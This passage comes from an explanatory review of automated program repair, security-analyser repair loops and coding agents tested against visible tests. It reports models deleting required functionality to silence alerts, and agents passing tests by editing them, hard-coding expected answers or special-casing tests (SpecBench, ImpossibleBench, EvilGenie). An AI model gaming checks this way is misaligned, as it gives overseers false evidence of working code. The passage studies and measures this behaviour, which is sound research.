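The study's "Silenced" category is broader than this. If the repairer fixed the `ping` line correctly but the site still showed invoices to the wrong people, the alert would count as Silenced because the program as a whole would be insecure. Lunghi and colleagues therefore treat their Silenced counts as upper bounds. The true number could be much lower, since 34 of the 57 Silenced alerts came from the XML rule. Replacing the XML reader usually fixes the fault, and many of those programs probably had a second, unrelated weakness.

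### Insecure code without an alert

On SecEvalPlus, the unguided models produced about 531 working programs that failed a security test, counting repeated runs. The analysers flagged about 26 of them, with a rate between 4.2% and 5.6% for each model. A loop that runs until the analyser reports nothing would accept nearly all of these programs without revising them.

Alerts were also a poor guide to whether a program was insecure. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of DeepSeek's flagged working programs and 41.0% of all its working programs, so picking programs at random would have found insecure ones about as often as picking flagged ones.

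### An alert that contradicts the task

BaxBench requires each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, so it accepts connections from other machines. The tests run outside the server's container (an isolated environment for running software) and can't reach it otherwise. But a Semgrep rule flags this setting, because on an ordinary computer it can expose a program that should be private.

In 83 cases the rule fired and the unguided program worked. In 79 of them the models overcomplied and removed the required setting, usually by making the server accept connections only from its own machine. The instruction to put the task first made little difference, perhaps because the system deleted the required address each time a model wrote it, then repeated the objection. The model could keep the address only by writing it again.

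Human developers tend to ignore false alarms, which at least leaves working code alone. The models behave more like the medical rewriter that turned correct claims into errors, though not always. When a rule flagged web requests to user-supplied addresses, which many RiskyPy tasks call for, DeepSeek kept the requests in 53% of cases.

The network setting also makes the share of servers compromised misleading on its own, because an attacker can't reach the server either. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's servers that attacks compromised fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. No attacks succeeded against the servers from FDSP with Bandit, but only 2.4% of those servers worked.

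A program that deletes the requested operation may pass its security tests because it never reaches the vulnerable code. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) therefore counts a program as a success only if it passes both functional and security tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) suggests that several methods for making generated code safer may work partly by giving up functionality to make the code appear more secure.

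The size of the effect depends on how one measures it. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) reports that analysers overstate security by a factor of 7 to 22. This factor compares the share of programs an analyser passes with the share that are both secure and working. Between 37% and 60% of the programs didn't work, so much of the factor reflects broken code rather than vulnerabilities the analysers missed.

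### The same loop with newer models

The Qwen models are old, and a better model might make better use of the alerts. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran an analyser loop on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and had fewer findings. Kadam compared the loop with a single attempt and with a simpler method that used the same budget. In the simpler method, the model writes four programs, and a ranker picks the one with the fewest weighted findings among those that pass the visible tests.

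| Model | Flagged for security: single attempt | Best of four | Loop | Working and secure: single attempt | Best of four | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | 31.2% | 13.8% | 58.5% | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9% | 37.8% | 16.1% | 26.4% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.7% | 38.3% | 16.5% | 30.2% | 37.1% | 36.3% |

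The flagged shares come from one set of tasks and the shares of working, secure programs from BaxBench, so, unlike in the RiskyPy results, the two measures don't cover the same programs. Still, the loop cut the flagged share by about two thirds for every model and raised the share of working, secure programs by only 3 to 6 points. That rise is significant for the two Gemma models. A repair loop with an analyser therefore seems to help, but choosing the best of four attempts helped about as much, and none of the differences between the two methods in the share of working, secure programs is significant.

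Kadam's loop also avoided the collapse seen with FDSP on BaxBench. One reason may be that the code had to pass the visible tests, although test suites also have gaps.

### When suppressing a warning is right

Sometimes the best response to an alert is to leave the code unchanged and suppress the warning, which most analysers allow a programmer to do with a comment. On BaxBench, keeping the required address and adding such a comment would have cleared the alert without breaking the server.

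*CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) presents a system that decides whether a warning is valid before acting on it. The system checks whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix would damage the program. It then repairs the code behind valid warnings and suppresses the rest. It classified 304 of 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects as false alarms. Most of the 1,000 warnings were about code quality, and about 3% concerned security.

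In one case, the analyser SonarQube warned that a method seemed to pass two arguments in the wrong order. The method, `compareNewerIsGreater`, is supposed to return the opposite of `compareNewerIsLower`, and it does so by calling that method with the arguments swapped. "Correcting" the order would have broken it. After reading both methods and the places that use them, the system left the code as it was and added a comment:

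```java
return compareNewerIsLower(version2, version1); //NOSONAR Intentional param inversion
```

A reviewer can check this quickly. The edit doesn't change what the program does, it affects one line, and the method names confirm the reason given. Compare an invented suppression of the `ping` alert, using Bandit's own marker:

```python
subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)  # nosec B602 - trusted input
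```

This has the same form, but the address comes from a visitor, so the stated reason is false and the suppression hides a real defect. The suppression would be justified if the program always supplied the address itself. The reviewer has to trace where `host` comes from to discover the problem. The comment shows where to look, whereas the version with `sh` leaves no sign that there was ever an alert.

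One of the researchers checked 100 of the system's suppressions by hand and found that 19 had hidden a valid warning. The 100 came from a sample with one warning per rule, so the rate among all 304 could be different. The system's automatic checks were little help in finding such mistakes. They required the project to build, the warning to disappear without new ones, and the tests to pass, and 303 of the 304 suppressions passed. A suppression comment can hardly fail these checks, because it doesn't change how the program behaves.

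Human developers make similar mistakes. *Quieting the Static* (2023) cautions that a suppressed warning isn't always a false alarm, and that a suppression that was right when written can later hide something else. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied ten Python projects in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* and found 59 suppressions that may have unintentionally hidden at least 184 later warnings. About half of the suppressions in the projects' latest versions no longer affected any warning.

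A narrow suppression reduces this risk, but each option in SonarQube is too broad in one respect. The comment `//NOSONAR` covers only one line but hides every kind of warning on it. The alternative names a single rule but applies to a whole method or class, including code added later. Joos and colleagues told their system to prefer `//NOSONAR`. Microsoft (2025) has updated its C++ analyser to make suppressions easier to track and justify, so that reviewers can audit them separately from open warnings.

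## Automated program repair: patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug

Unlike a security analyser, a test suite can check whether a program gives the right output, but only for the inputs somebody thought to test. Researchers built repair loops around test suites well before language models could write useful code, and others later checked the accepted repairs.

### How GenProg searches for a repair

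GenProg, a repair tool for C programs that Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues described in *GenProg* (2012), works as follows:

1. The user supplies the faulty program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and other tests that pass and should continue to pass.
2. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. It concentrates its changes on statements that only the failing test reaches.
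3. It creates variants of the program by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or swapping two statements.
4. It runs the tests on each variant, favours those that pass more tests, and recombines and mutates them.
5. It stops when a variant passes every test or time runs out. It then strips out any changes that the variant doesn't need to pass.

This is *generate-and-validate* repair. The test suite is the checker, and the failing test is its flag.

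Le Goues and colleagues knew that a patch could pass the tests without properly fixing the bug. They give the example of a web server that crashes when a request's stated length is negative. A variant that ignores all requests no longer crashes, so it passes the failing test. They therefore recommend also testing that the server can still deliver a page. With both tests in place, GenProg fixed the bug properly by copying a length check from another part of the server's code.

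A patch is *plausible* if the patched program passes every test in the suite, and *correct* if it fixes the bug without breaking anything else. GenProg can only establish that a patch is plausible.

### The patches that GenProg and its successors accepted

Later in 2012, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches and the patches from two successors, RSRepair and AE. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or making a function return early.

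| Tool | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

(The last column counts an inserted return or exit as a deletion. RSRepair's developers reported on only 24 of the bugs. Of the 105 "bugs", 36 were really deliberate changes to what the program does.)

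The drop from the first column to the second means that most of the accepted patches didn't pass the tests. They were accepted because of faults in the scripts that ran the tests. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program reported a normal exit and didn't check the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. Some patches made PHP crash, which crashed the script too, and GenProg counted the crash as a pass. Of the 167 PHP patches GenProg accepted, 138 failed at least one test.

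The drop from the second column to the third comes from the tests themselves. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so a patch that deleted the feature passed every test. One patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, a safety check rejected some valid input, and the patches deleted the check, which reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code remotely.

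Kali did at least as well as the other three tools, so their more elaborate searches had no measurable advantage over deletion on these bugs. Kali got its three correct patches because deletion is occasionally the right fix. Qi and colleagues also point out that a wrong deletion often shows a programmer where the bug is.

### A deletion patch in code

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, give an example from a Java library for drawing charts. Drawing a pie chart that has no data set raises an exception, meaning that the program stops with an error. The tool jKali, a Java version of Kali, repaired the method as follows (simplified):

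```java
public void draw(...) {
    if (true) return;    // added by jKali
    // the original drawing code, which now never runs
}
```

The failing test amounts to this:

```java
@Test
public void chartWithoutData() {
    pieChart(null).draw(canvas);    // fails if an exception occurs
}
```

After the patch, the method returns before it can raise an exception, so the test passes. Another test, which draws a chart with one missing value, also checks only that no exception occurs. It passed before the patch and still passes, although the program no longer draws any pie charts. A test that drew an ordinary chart and checked that the image wasn't blank would have rejected the patch.

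### Judging patches by a second test suite

Qi and colleagues judged each patch by hand. Smith, Barr and colleagues used a method that scales better in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They gave the repair tool one test suite and judged its patches with another.

Their programs came from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Davis, where students had submitted 998 distinct faulty versions of six small programs. For each program, the instructor had written a *black-box* test suite based on the assignment alone. The researchers added a *white-box* suite, generated from a model solution to exercise every branch of its code. Each suite had 6 to 10 tests.

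GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later renamed RSRepair) tried to repair 778 of these versions against the black-box tests. For both tools, the median patch passed only 75% of the white-box tests. Researchers call this *overfitting*, a machine-learning term for a solution that fits the examples used to find it but not new ones.

Smith and colleagues also gave the tools random subsets of the black-box suite, from a quarter of the tests to all of them. Patches made with more tests passed more of the held-out tests. This trend was statistically significant but not strong.

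Many patches broke behaviour that had worked. TrpAutoRepair did more damage the better the program was to begin with, and often left it worse than before. With GenProg, the trend ran slightly the other way. Its patches tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed if the program had initially passed fewer than three quarters of the repair tests, and roughly broke even above that. (Smith and colleagues also conclude that both tools did more good than harm on programs that failed many tests, which doesn't fit their own trend line for GenProg.)

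The students' final versions also failed held-out tests, at a rate not significantly different from the tools'. While working, the students could see how many black-box tests they had passed, but not the tests themselves. Hiding the tests evidently didn't prevent the problem, perhaps because some students stopped as soon as the count showed that every test had passed.

### Two patches for one bug

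One assignment was to return the median of three numbers, n1, n2 and n3. A student's version was nearly right, but it returned nothing when n3 was the median and n1 was the largest. In this case GenProg worked from the white-box suite, and one of its patches dropped a condition and added this rule:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

In another run, with the same tests but a different random seed, GenProg kept the student's conditions and returned n3 if none of them applied.

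| Input | Correct answer | Student's version | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (repair test) | 1 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 (held out) | 6 | nothing | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Of the six repair tests, only the one with 2, 0 and 1 has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the median happens to be the third number. The new rule therefore gives the right answer on every test GenProg ran. On the held-out suite, it fixes one failure but causes two new ones.

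The second patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues call it reasonable except for some equality checks inherited from the student, such as returning n1 whenever it equals n2, which they consider incorrect. Those checks are right, because if two of three numbers are equal, their shared value is the median. Both patches passed the same six tests, and GenProg would have stopped at whichever it found first.

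### Tools that solve for a repair

A second family of tools works out from the tests what value a suspicious expression would need in each case, then constructs an expression that has those values, rather than mutating code at random. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) tested four of these tools: Angelix, two variants of it, and an older tool called SemFix. They used some of the student programs from the earlier study and a set of programming-contest entries called Codeflaws, which also comes with two test suites.

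Le and colleagues counted a patch as overfitting if it failed even one held-out test. Across the four tools, 252 of 310 patches to the student programs (81%) and 238 of 320 patches on Codeflaws (74%) overfitted. Averaging the tools' separate rates gives 81% for the student programs and 73% for Codeflaws, and later papers quote the result as 73% to 81%. The lowest rate for a single tool was 54%, for Angelix on Codeflaws.

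In a small example from Le and colleagues, the tests require an expression to equal 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both y − x and x pass, so the tests don't determine which is correct. The tools returned the first expression that passed, without comparing it with others. Angelix prefers expressions that resemble the original code, which may be why it did better than its two variants.

Unlike Smith and colleagues, Le and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger test suites, though their counts are hard to interpret. On Codeflaws, the share of Angelix's patches that overfitted fell from 88% with a quarter of the tests to 79% with three quarters and 54% with all of them. But another full-suite run, which used all the tests from the start to derive the required values, had a rate of 81%.

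### Why better tests help but can't settle the matter

A function that takes two digits and returns one digit has 100 possible inputs and 10 possible outputs, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ such functions. Each test specifies the output for one input and rules out nine tenths of the functions that remain. Ten tests leave 10⁹⁰ functions that pass, and 99 tests leave 10. Real programs have far more possible inputs, and no test suite covers them all.

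The raw count exaggerates the problem, because a repair tool considers only a tiny fraction of these functions. Suppose the patches within its reach include c correct ones and w that are plausible but wrong. If the tool tries patches in random order and stops at the first that passes, the chance that it returns a correct one is

c / (c + w)

If one correct patch and nine wrong ones pass the tests, a patch picked at random from them has a 10% chance of being correct. If better tests eliminate eight of the wrong patches, the chance rises to 50%. When there is no correct patch among the candidates, better tests can still keep a wrong patch from being accepted, but they can't produce a correct one.

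To improve GenProg's tests, Qi and colleagues fixed the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those, GenProg found no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg could not generate most of the correct patches. Another tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have produced only 3 of those.

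A program can easily generate new test inputs, but somebody still has to determine the correct output for each one. If the expected outputs come from the faulty program, the new tests may enforce the bug. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) evaluated generated tests on 224 real bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of faults in Java projects. The extra tests sometimes changed which patch a tool returned, but they were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones.

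These error rates come from tools that used almost no information about a program beyond its code and tests, so they don't reliably indicate how often a language model's plausible patches are wrong today. A language model can also use variable names, comments and the bug report, and it tends to propose code that a programmer might write, so it may reach a correct patch before a wrong one that also passes. The tests still can't be used to tell the two apart, and this problem also applies to coding agents that build whole systems against tests.

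### Assessing patches that already pass

Because a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, researchers have looked for other ways to recognise correct patches. This is easiest when a human fix already exists. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, generated about 4.5 million tests from programmers' fixes and ran them on 638 patches from 14 repair tools. They counted a patch as wrong if the patched program behaved differently from the human-fixed one. This method caught 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled as overfitting (72%) and wrongly rejected about 2% of the correct ones.

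The method suits research better than everyday repair, because anyone who already has the correct fix doesn't need another. It did reveal that 10 patches were wrong, although the researchers who first assessed them had called them correct. For another bug, three tools produced the same patch. One team labelled it correct, another overfitting, and a third couldn't decide. A panel of outside experts then judged it to be overfitting, but after Ye and colleagues discussed it with two of the teams, they agreed that it was correct.

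Xiong and colleagues developed a way to detect wrong patches without a human fix. They assume that a correct patch changes the program's behaviour on the failing test but leaves it mostly unchanged on the passing tests. The pie-chart patch violates this assumption because the test with the missing value used to execute the drawing code and now skips it. On 139 patches, the method blocked 56% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones.

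A newer approach trains a classifier on patches that people have labelled. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a small language model to recognise code that behaves the same despite looking different, such as after a variable is renamed. It then trains the model to separate correct patches from overfitting ones. On 2,274 plausible patches for Defects4J bugs, from more than 30 repair tools, the model had an accuracy of 88.4%, a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 88.7%.

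Those three figures imply that about half of the patches were wrong and that ComPass classified about 88% of each kind correctly. How useful that is depends on the tool that writes the patches. The table applies the 88% to 1,000 plausible patches.

| Share of patches that are correct | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, about GenProg's rate | 44 | 114 | 28% |
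| 20% | 176 | 96 | 65% |
| 50% | 440 | 60 | 88% |
| 90% | 792 | 12 | 99% |

When the repair tool is very good, the classifier's rejections become unreliable. In the last row, the classifier rejects more correct patches (108) than wrong ones (88). The cardiology fact-checker had a similar problem because most of the claims it judged were true.

ComPass's results also come from patches that repair tools wrote without its feedback. In a repair loop, the tool might submit a new patch each time the classifier rejects one. If it can produce only wrong patches for a bug, and each has an independent 12% chance of being accepted, the chance that the loop accepts one within five attempts is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. A tool that learned from the rejections could get a wrong patch accepted sooner.

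## Coding agents that iterate against visible tests

GenProg and its successors changed a few statements in programs that mostly worked. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, may write a whole program from a description and then revise it until the tests pass. Few developers closely read tens of thousands of generated lines, so the test suite is often the only check on the result.

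### One program, two test suites

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks that compare a program's results on such a test suite with how well the program works. Each task asks for a complete piece of systems software. The researchers' own versions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

The agent receives a written specification, some skeleton code and a suite of visible tests, averaging 59 per task, which it can run after every change. When it finishes, the researchers run a second, hidden suite, averaging 93 tests. Each visible test exercises one feature, while the hidden tests combine those features, and the specification warns the agent that people using the program will combine them too. The researchers' own version passes both suites, so every task is solvable.

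The *gap* is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

One task is a database that answers queries in SQL, the usual language for databases. In SQL, `JOIN` matches rows from two tables, `GROUP BY` collects rows into groups, and `HAVING` keeps only the groups that meet a condition. The visible suite tests these commands separately. A hidden test might contain a query like this invented one, which lists the departments with more than ten employees:

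```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments
  ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

After the join, the program has to keep track of which table each column came from, or the grouping step can't find `departments.name`. In one of the databases that Zhao and colleagues inspected, the agent had written separate code for each command, and the grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table. This database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. (The percentages sound more exact than they are. The task has 15 visible and 11 hidden tests, so one hidden test is worth 9 points.)

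### What widened the gap

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total. Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode used a range of other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. Every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those scores were almost useless for telling which model had written the better program, but scores on the hidden tests differed widely.

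The gap between visible and hidden test pass rates tended to be larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' own version. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test but no hidden ones.

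Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The 2,000 runs also cover only 30 tasks, and length is confounded with language, since all the long tasks are in C or Go and most of the short ones are in Python. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the real cause is the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of features. That seems right, but testing it would require varying the interactions while keeping length constant.

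Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by MMLU, an old multiple-choice exam on general knowledge, which is an odd way to measure coding ability. The relationship also can't be very close, because Claude Code still had average gaps of 43 to 48 points with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models available in early 2026.

### More steps

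Zhao and colleagues found that the gap didn't close over longer runs, as it should have if agents started with a brittle program and later reworked it into a coherent one. They tracked the gap at every step, both for typical runs (the average of the middle half) and for the 90th percentile. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout for all three agents. Codex and Claude Code began with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but theirs clearly grew in the later steps. The most severe gaps lasted for the whole run and often widened.

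The gap can widen while the program improves. Suppose a program passes 40% of the visible tests and 30% of the hidden ones after two steps, and 100% and 70% after twenty. The gap has tripled, from 10 points to 30, but the program is also much better. A program that does nothing fails both suites and has a gap of zero, which is why some of the C compilers in the study had no gap. Determining whether the later steps did harm would require the hidden score at each step as well as the gap.

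An earlier study by the same team, reprinted in an appendix, used a sharper measure. Three models from late 2025 spent 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The team counted a case as reward hacking if the program ran faster by itself but did not speed up the training of a full model that used it. The share of these cases rose from 26% at step 10 to 58% at step 100.

That is a large increase, and programs that improved slightly less than they appeared to can't explain it, because the programs counted here brought no real gain. But some cases may be legitimate optimizations of small programs that barely affect total training time. If a program takes up 1% of that time, doubling its speed saves half a percent, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The share could also have risen because more runs had found an isolated speedup by step 100, since a run without one can't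 count as a hack.

### Keeping the version with the best score

The agents ran inside an outer loop that decided which version of the program to work on next. Zhao and colleagues tried three of these:

- *Linear* revises the latest version each time and returns the last one.
- *Autoresearch* also makes one change after another, but keeps the version with the best visible score so far.
- *AIDE* explores several branches and continues from the version with the best visible score.

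Comparing Linear with Autoresearch comes closest to isolating the effect of keeping the best version, and that effect was inconsistent. With Claude Code, the choice of loop hardly mattered. With Codex, Autoresearch had the largest gap and AIDE the best hidden score. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap and the other two did better. During a run, the typical gap stayed flatter under Autoresearch than under the other two, but it never reached zero.

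These results may be mixed partly because the visible scores were so close to the maximum. No loop can use the visible score to choose between two versions that both pass every visible test.

The choice of which version to return matters more when a version scores well for a bad reason. In one run on the C compiler task, Codex produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a program that compiled nothing and only stored the expected answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the second program for its higher visible score and discarded the real compiler. Returning the latest version wouldn't reliably avoid this, since it might also be the one with the stored answers.

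Keeping the best version can work well if the visible score is closely tied to the goal. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 speed up existing code in up to five rounds and kept the fastest version that passed the tests. Hidden tests then timed the code on other workloads in GSO, a set of 102 such tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which the result was correct and about as fast as a human expert's, leaving out solutions that a detector flagged as hacks.

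| Method | Matched the expert on GSO |
|---|---|
| OpenHands, an ordinary coding agent | 19.6% |
| Best of five OpenHands attempts, chosen with the hidden results | 26.5% |
| Loop that returns only timings | 29.4% |
| PerfAgent, which adds test failures and a summary of where the time goes | 39.2% |

The loops ran on a different agent framework from OpenHands, so not all of the difference comes from iteration. Still, PerfAgent did better on unseen workloads than five attempts with a perfect selector, so more rounds against a visible score don't always take an agent further from the real goal.

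Deng and colleagues also measured the effect of a single flaw in the timing script. On a second set of 100 tasks, the loop with only timings appeared to match the expert on 62%, but the detector flagged 18 of its solutions. Most of these saved the result of a calculation and reused it, because the script timed the same calculation many times. When the researchers timed only the first run, the apparent score fell to 49% and the number of flagged solutions to 3. Excluding flagged solutions, the score went from 44% to 46%, so fixing the flaw did not reduce real performance.

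### Is the whole gap gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap reward hacking. They write that because the hidden tests add no new requirements, any gap above zero reflects an agent gaming the visible tests. But when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features didn't work together or the program missed unusual cases. They say outright that the agent was not deliberately hacking with the SQL database.

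An agent can game a checker without intending to, so a lack of intent doesn't rule out gaming. But an agent that implements `GROUP BY` for a single table has fixed a real defect, even if the command still fails after a join. If the agent stops there, its work is unfinished, and the visible tests didn't detect the remaining defect.

Combined tests are also harder, which produces a gap without any gaming. In an invented example, every feature works by itself, and any two features work together with a probability of 90%, independently of the other pairs. The program passes all the single-feature tests. It passes 90% of the tests that combine two features. A test that combines four features involves six pairs, so the program passes only

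0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

of those, and the gap is 47 points. Adding features to each test widens the gap, even though the program hasn't changed.

One compiler in the study suggests how large a gap the tests alone can create. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it in a separate project, against a standard suite of over 900 C programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for C compilers and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Gaming can't explain this gap, because the compiler wasn't developed against the visible tests. Nearly all of its extra failures were on faulty C programs that it accepted but should have rejected.

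Zhao and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking of the other suite, which contains only valid programs. The lack of faulty programs in that suite seems enough to explain it. Rejecting faulty programs is also a separate skill, so the hidden tests for this task do more than combine the features in the visible ones. For agents using AIDE on the same task, the median gap was 55 points. Some of the other 40 points may well come from gaming, but a less complete compiler would also explain them.

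Another experiment helps separate the causes. Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible suite and left the hidden suite unchanged. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so those agents could evidently make the commands work together once a failing test required it. On several other tasks the gap hardly moved, which suggests the agents couldn't write the program in the first place. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to conflicting demands on code whose parts depend heavily on each other.

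The gap is therefore a good measure of how much a visible score overstates a program's quality, but not of how often agents cheat.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating directly by using tests that no correct program could pass, so unfinished work can't explain a pass. It takes 103 competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug-fixing tasks in real Python projects from SWE-bench, and changes their tests to contradict the task description. In the *one-off* version, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 5 when the function should return 4. In the *conflicting* version, the correct test stays and a wrong one is added, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5.

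The agent can read and edit the tests, but it is instructed not to edit them and to stop and explain if a test contradicts the description. It has up to ten submissions and learns after each one which tests failed, and every pass counts as cheating.

GPT-5, from August 2025, cheated on 76% of the one-off bug-fixing tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off competition problems. There is very little excuse for passing a conflicting test, whereas a model could pass a one-off test because it took the test to be a better guide than the description to what the user wants. Yet Claude Opus 4.1, also from August 2025, passed 50% of the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, passed 49%.

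Some models edited the tests, and some wrote code that special-cased them or rigged the comparison. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects. All the rates in this table are for the conflicting version.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Competition problems | 92% | 1% |
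| Stricter instructions | o3 | Competition problems | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Bug fixing | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Bug fixing | 55% | 50% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Average of all models | Bug fixing | 33% | 38% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | Bug fixing | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | Bug fixing | 49% | 12% |

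The loosest instructions were to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible here, so a high cheating rate under them isn't surprising. The strictest were to stop at a faulty test and not to shape the code around it. These nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-5 on the short problems but had much less effect in real projects.

Repeated feedback raised the cheating rate by 5 percentage points on average. It also raised the share of unaltered tasks that the models solved from 80% to 83%. In one run, GPT-5 noticed that a test contradicted itself, said it would follow its instructions, and submitted a correct solution, which the loop reported as a failure. After five failed submissions, the model wrote code that made the contradictory test pass. Giving models the option to stop and ask for a human worked well for GPT-5 and o3, but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

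Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate almost to zero, since a model can hardly satisfy a wrong expectation it has never seen, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests without editing them restored most of the lost performance. Read-only access also reduced cheating, particularly by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, but it did not prevent other methods of cheating.

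Stronger models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. These findings are compatible if the SpecBench gap is mostly unfinished work, because a more capable model leaves less unfinished but is also better at finding a way to pass an impossible test. Consistent with this, the models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies tested different models. The models in *ImpossibleBench* all date from 2025, so its cheating rates may not hold for current models.

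### Reading the code instead of running more tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied tasks that can mostly be passed without cheating in *EvilGenie*. They gave three agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let them read and edit the test files. On the 145 problems with sound tests, blatant cheating was rare. GPT-5 wrote the expected answers into its program on 0.7% of these problems and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 2.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, but it once altered the test script.

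The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's rules. Hard-coding was much more common on these, with four cases for GPT-5, three for Claude and two for Gemini. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the finding in *ImpossibleBench* that faulty tests make cheating more likely.

Gabor and colleagues then compared ways of detecting it. One was a language-model judge that read the problem and the finished program. Another was a set of hidden tests, up to ten per problem. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. The hidden tests did worse. Fourteen programs passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden one:

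- 7 were cheating.
- 3 used a shortcut that works only for some inputs, such as always printing 0 when the input is large.
- 4 were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

The judge correctly classified the honest attempts. Three more shortcut programs by Claude passed the hidden tests as well.

The judge's record is less reliable than it appears, because the data set for comparing judges held only 12 real cases of cheating. The researchers also reviewed mainly the programs that a judge or one of the automatic checks had flagged, and assumed that nearly all the rest were free of cheating, so a cheat that escaped every method would not be counted as a miss.

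*SpecBench* relies on hidden tests and *EvilGenie* found that they added little, but their hidden tests were very different. *EvilGenie* held out a random 30% of each problem's existing tests. Such tests catch a program that has memorised the visible answers, but they miss whatever the full suite misses. If no test in the suite has a large input whose answer isn't 0, the held-out tests won't expose a program that returns 0 for every large input. *SpecBench* used hidden tests written to differ systematically from the visible ones, which is why it found so many more failures.

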